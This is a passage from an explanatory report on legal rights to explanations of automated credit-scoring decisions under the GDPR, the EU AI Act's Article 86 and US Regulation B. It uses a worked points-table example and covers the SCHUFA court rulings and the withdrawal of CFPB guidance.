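The right covers only decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score can count as such a decision. The business that receives the score must rely on it substantially, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Without the CJEU's ruling, a credit bureau could have argued that it only supplied a number and that the phone company made the decision.

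### A score that an applicant can add up

A points-based credit score gives an applicant points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off. In this invented example, a phone company accepts anyone with at least 65 points out of 100. Eva applies for a contract:

| Factor | Points available | Eva's record | Eva's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills in the past three years | None: 45. One: 25. Two or more: 0 | One | 25 |
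| Time at current address | Five years or more: 15. One year to under five: 10. Under one year: 0 | Eight months | 0 |
| Age of oldest bank account | Ten years or more: 25. Two years to under ten: 15. Under two years: 5 | Six years | 15 |
| Credit applications in the past 12 months | None or one: 15. Two or three: 10. Four or more: 0 | Three | 10 |
| Total | | | 50 |

The company could send her this explanation:

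> We refused your application because you scored 50 points and we require 65. You received 25 of 45 points because you had one unpaid bill in the past three years, and 0 of 15 because you have lived at your address for only eight months. You received 15 of 25 points for the age of your bank account and 10 of 15 for your recent credit applications. With no unpaid bill, you would have scored 70 and we would have accepted you. If our record of the bill is wrong, please tell us.

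This is a built-in explanation. The letter and the table together contain all four items on the expert's list. They would probably also meet the CJEU's standard, because a short sum is much easier to follow than the complex formulas the judgment describes.

The letter states the smallest change that would reverse the refusal, counting each move from one band to the next as one step. Eva can check this by recalculating her score with one factor improved at a time. Removing the unpaid bill gives 70 points, which is above the 65 she needs. Moving up one band for either her address or her bank account gives 60, and moving up one band for credit applications gives 55.

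If the bill really was unpaid, another change may help her more. Once she has lived at her address for a year and made no more than one credit application in the previous 12 months, she will gain 15 points and reach exactly 65. She might manage this within months, while the bill could stay on her record for years. A company that wants to help applicants should therefore mention changes they can make, as well as the smallest change. Neither statement guarantees her a contract, because the company could raise the cut-off before she applies again.

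### What a points table leaves out

In November 2025, a court in Wiesbaden applied the CJEU's judgment to SCHUFA. SCHUFA had given a score of 85.96% to a loan applicant with no record of missed payments. A bank treated that score as a high risk and refused the applicant a 5,000-euro loan. According to PPC Land, the court held that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on the score, and explain how changes in the data would alter the score and why those data help predict whether someone will pay. SCHUFA may keep its formulas secret. The court allowed an appeal.

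Eva's letter would not fully meet these requirements. To rank the factors, the company has to choose a comparison. Compared with the maximum score for each factor, Eva lost 20 points for the unpaid bill and 15 for her address, so the bill comes first. But if the average applicant gets 33 points for bills and 12 for time at an address, Eva is 8 points below average for bills and 12 below for her address, so the address comes first. Both rankings are correct, and Eva can reproduce them if the company tells her which comparison it used.

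Like MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the table lacks a justification. It doesn't show why people who have moved recently should be less likely to pay. The company would have to add evidence from its past customers, and Eva could then question whether that evidence justifies the 15 points.

SCHUFA has since introduced a real points-based score. According to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, it started on 17 March 2026 and uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 data points. Scores run from 0 to 999, and someone with no payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion, according to PwC Legal. Consumers can add up the published points themselves.

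The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) nevertheless collected complaints from people whose rating had fallen although their finances and payment behaviour had not changed. Some ratings dropped from "very good" or "excellent" to "good", "acceptable" or lower. One person said the change was neither transparent nor justified.

These complaints are about the change from the old model to the new one, not about difficulty adding up the points. PwC Legal notes that the two models' scores are not directly comparable. A published table can explain a person's current score, but not why the old model rated them better last year. SCHUFA could help by running both models on the person's record and explaining the main differences.

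### Explaining an opaque score

Suppose Eva's phone company instead uses an opaque model with 250 inputs. Its engineers could still find out what change would reverse the refusal by altering her record and running the model again. If the model accepts her when they remove the unpaid bill, they can tell her with complete accuracy that it would have accepted her without that bill. This explanation is post-hoc, but it comes from tests of the real model rather than from an imitation of it.

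It is harder to show that no smaller change would have worked. Eva's points table allows only 81 combinations of bands, so a court could check them all. If each of the 250 inputs had four alternative values, there would be 1,000 ways to change one input, about 498,000 ways to change two and about 165 million ways to change three. A computer can test many of these changes, but Eva can't do so without access to the model.

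Some of the altered records would also be unrealistic, like those that SHAP uses. For example, closing Eva's oldest bank account would change the age of her oldest account and the number of accounts she has, so a test of that step should change both.

A true statement about the unpaid bill can also hide more important factors in the decision. The opaque model might accept the same applicant if the record said "male" instead of "female", or gave an address in a richer district. The company could report only that a change to the unpaid bill would reverse the refusal. The CJEU requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used, which makes such omissions harder, but a list that includes "sex" and "address" would not show that either one decided the case.

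The engineers could also use SHAP, but as in the pneumonia case, another standard method might produce a different list of factors.

To verify a post-hoc explanation, a court would need:

- Eva's record exactly as the model received it, including any values that the company calculated from other data
- the version of the model and the cut-off in use on the day of the refusal
- the result that the phone company received and acted on
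- a way to run the model on altered records
- for an attribution, the method, the baseline and any random settings

The court's expert should begin by running the model on the original record. In CK's case, this could have shown at once whether the score in her letter came from the model behind the refusal. If the model reproduces the original result, the expert can test the company's stated change and then look for other changes the company did not mention.

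A court would need much of the same evidence for a points-based score, since a company could send Eva one table and use another. But checking the score would take less work, because anyone with the correct record and table can recalculate it by hand. Both sides could then easily see an error in the company's explanation.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. Article 86, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk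 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help a loan applicant if a bank employee considered an AI score together with other documents. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would normally rely on the GDPR. An article published by AlgoSoc argues that this restriction may limit Article 86's practical effect.

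In 2026, the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI because standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems such as credit scoring, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act.

The delay still affects the right indirectly, because it also covers the provision that defines which systems are high-risk. In slides on the original proposal, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until this provision applies. Article 86 may already apply, but it therefore has no practical effect. The adopted law postpones the same provision, so people will still have to wait until December 2027 to use the right.

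Some may have to wait longer, because under the amended transition rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. On this wording, a private bank that introduced a credit score in 2026 and left its design unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR could still require one.

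The courts have not yet settled how detailed an Article 86 explanation must be. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the CJEU's reading of the GDPR should also apply to Article 86, since both laws use similar words and aim to let people challenge decisions. The similar wording supports this argument, but a court could read "the main elements of the decision" as requiring less detail than "the procedure and principles actually applied". BEUC also wants official guidelines encouraging organisations to explain decisions without waiting for a request.

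### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a more specific duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give applicants the main reasons for refusing credit, which the law calls an adverse action. Regulation B implements the Act, and under the official interpretation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

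The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. The regulation does not set a number of reasons, but according to the interpretation, listing more than four is unlikely to help.

If an American lender had used the same points table to refuse Eva a loan, it could have told her only "unpaid bills" and "length of residence". Both reasons would be true, and she could check the record for an error. But she would not learn that she was 15 points short or that removing the bill would have reversed the decision.

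In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03*, the CFPB (2022) concluded that lenders still had to comply when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) warned lenders that use AI not to pick reasons from its sample form unless those reasons were specific and accurate.

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), says that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" and that the agency is reducing its enforcement. In January 2026, the CFPB withdrew another statement about the same Act, but that one concerned lenders' use of immigration status.

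Withdrawing guidance does not repeal a law or regulation, and the official interpretation still required accurate reasons in August 2026. A lender with an opaque model therefore has the same basic duty as before. But the regulator's statement that complexity is no excuse is no longer current, and federal enforcement is less likely. The CFPB said in its notice that other federal agencies and the states share many of its enforcement responsibilities, so a lender could still have to defend its reasons.

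### Whether the law favours built-in explanations

None of these laws requires a company to use a model with built-in explanations or bans opaque models. The best argument that they favour built-in explanations is that they require explanations to be accurate. The CJEU requires an account of what the company actually did, and Regulation B requires the lender to state factors it actually scored. A points table provides both directly, while a model that imitates an opaque score describes a different calculation.

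The CJEU also requires a company to find a way to explain each decision, even if it chooses a model with thousands of interacting parts. This gives lenders a financial reason to consider a simpler scoring model, particularly if the opaque one is only slightly more accurate.

There are good arguments on the other side. The CJEU accepts that a company does not have to disclose its full algorithm, and the changed-data explanation it suggests works for opaque models too. The court's demand for brevity can also count against a built-in explanation. For example, a full list of the terms in the additive model for hospital readmission would be accurate but far too long.

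The Wiesbaden ruling also lets SCHUFA keep its formulas secret. A company could use a readable points table internally but show an applicant only a ranking of factors, so the applicant could not check the result by adding up the points. American lenders can disclose even less, because they don't have to explain how a factor affected the result.

The GDPR right gives companies a moderate reason to prefer built-in explanations, because they are easier to defend if a court compares them with the model. The American accuracy rule also favors built-in explanations, but it requires less detail and federal enforcement of it is currently weaker. Article 86 gives companies no additional reason until at least December 2027.

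Even the GDPR's incentive depends on somebody making the comparison. Vienna's city council accepted Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting, although the score in that account apparently contradicted the refusal. If authorities accept explanations like this, a company with an opaque score has little reason to replace it. Authorities could change that by running companies' models on a sample of refused applicants and checking whether the stated reasons and changes hold.
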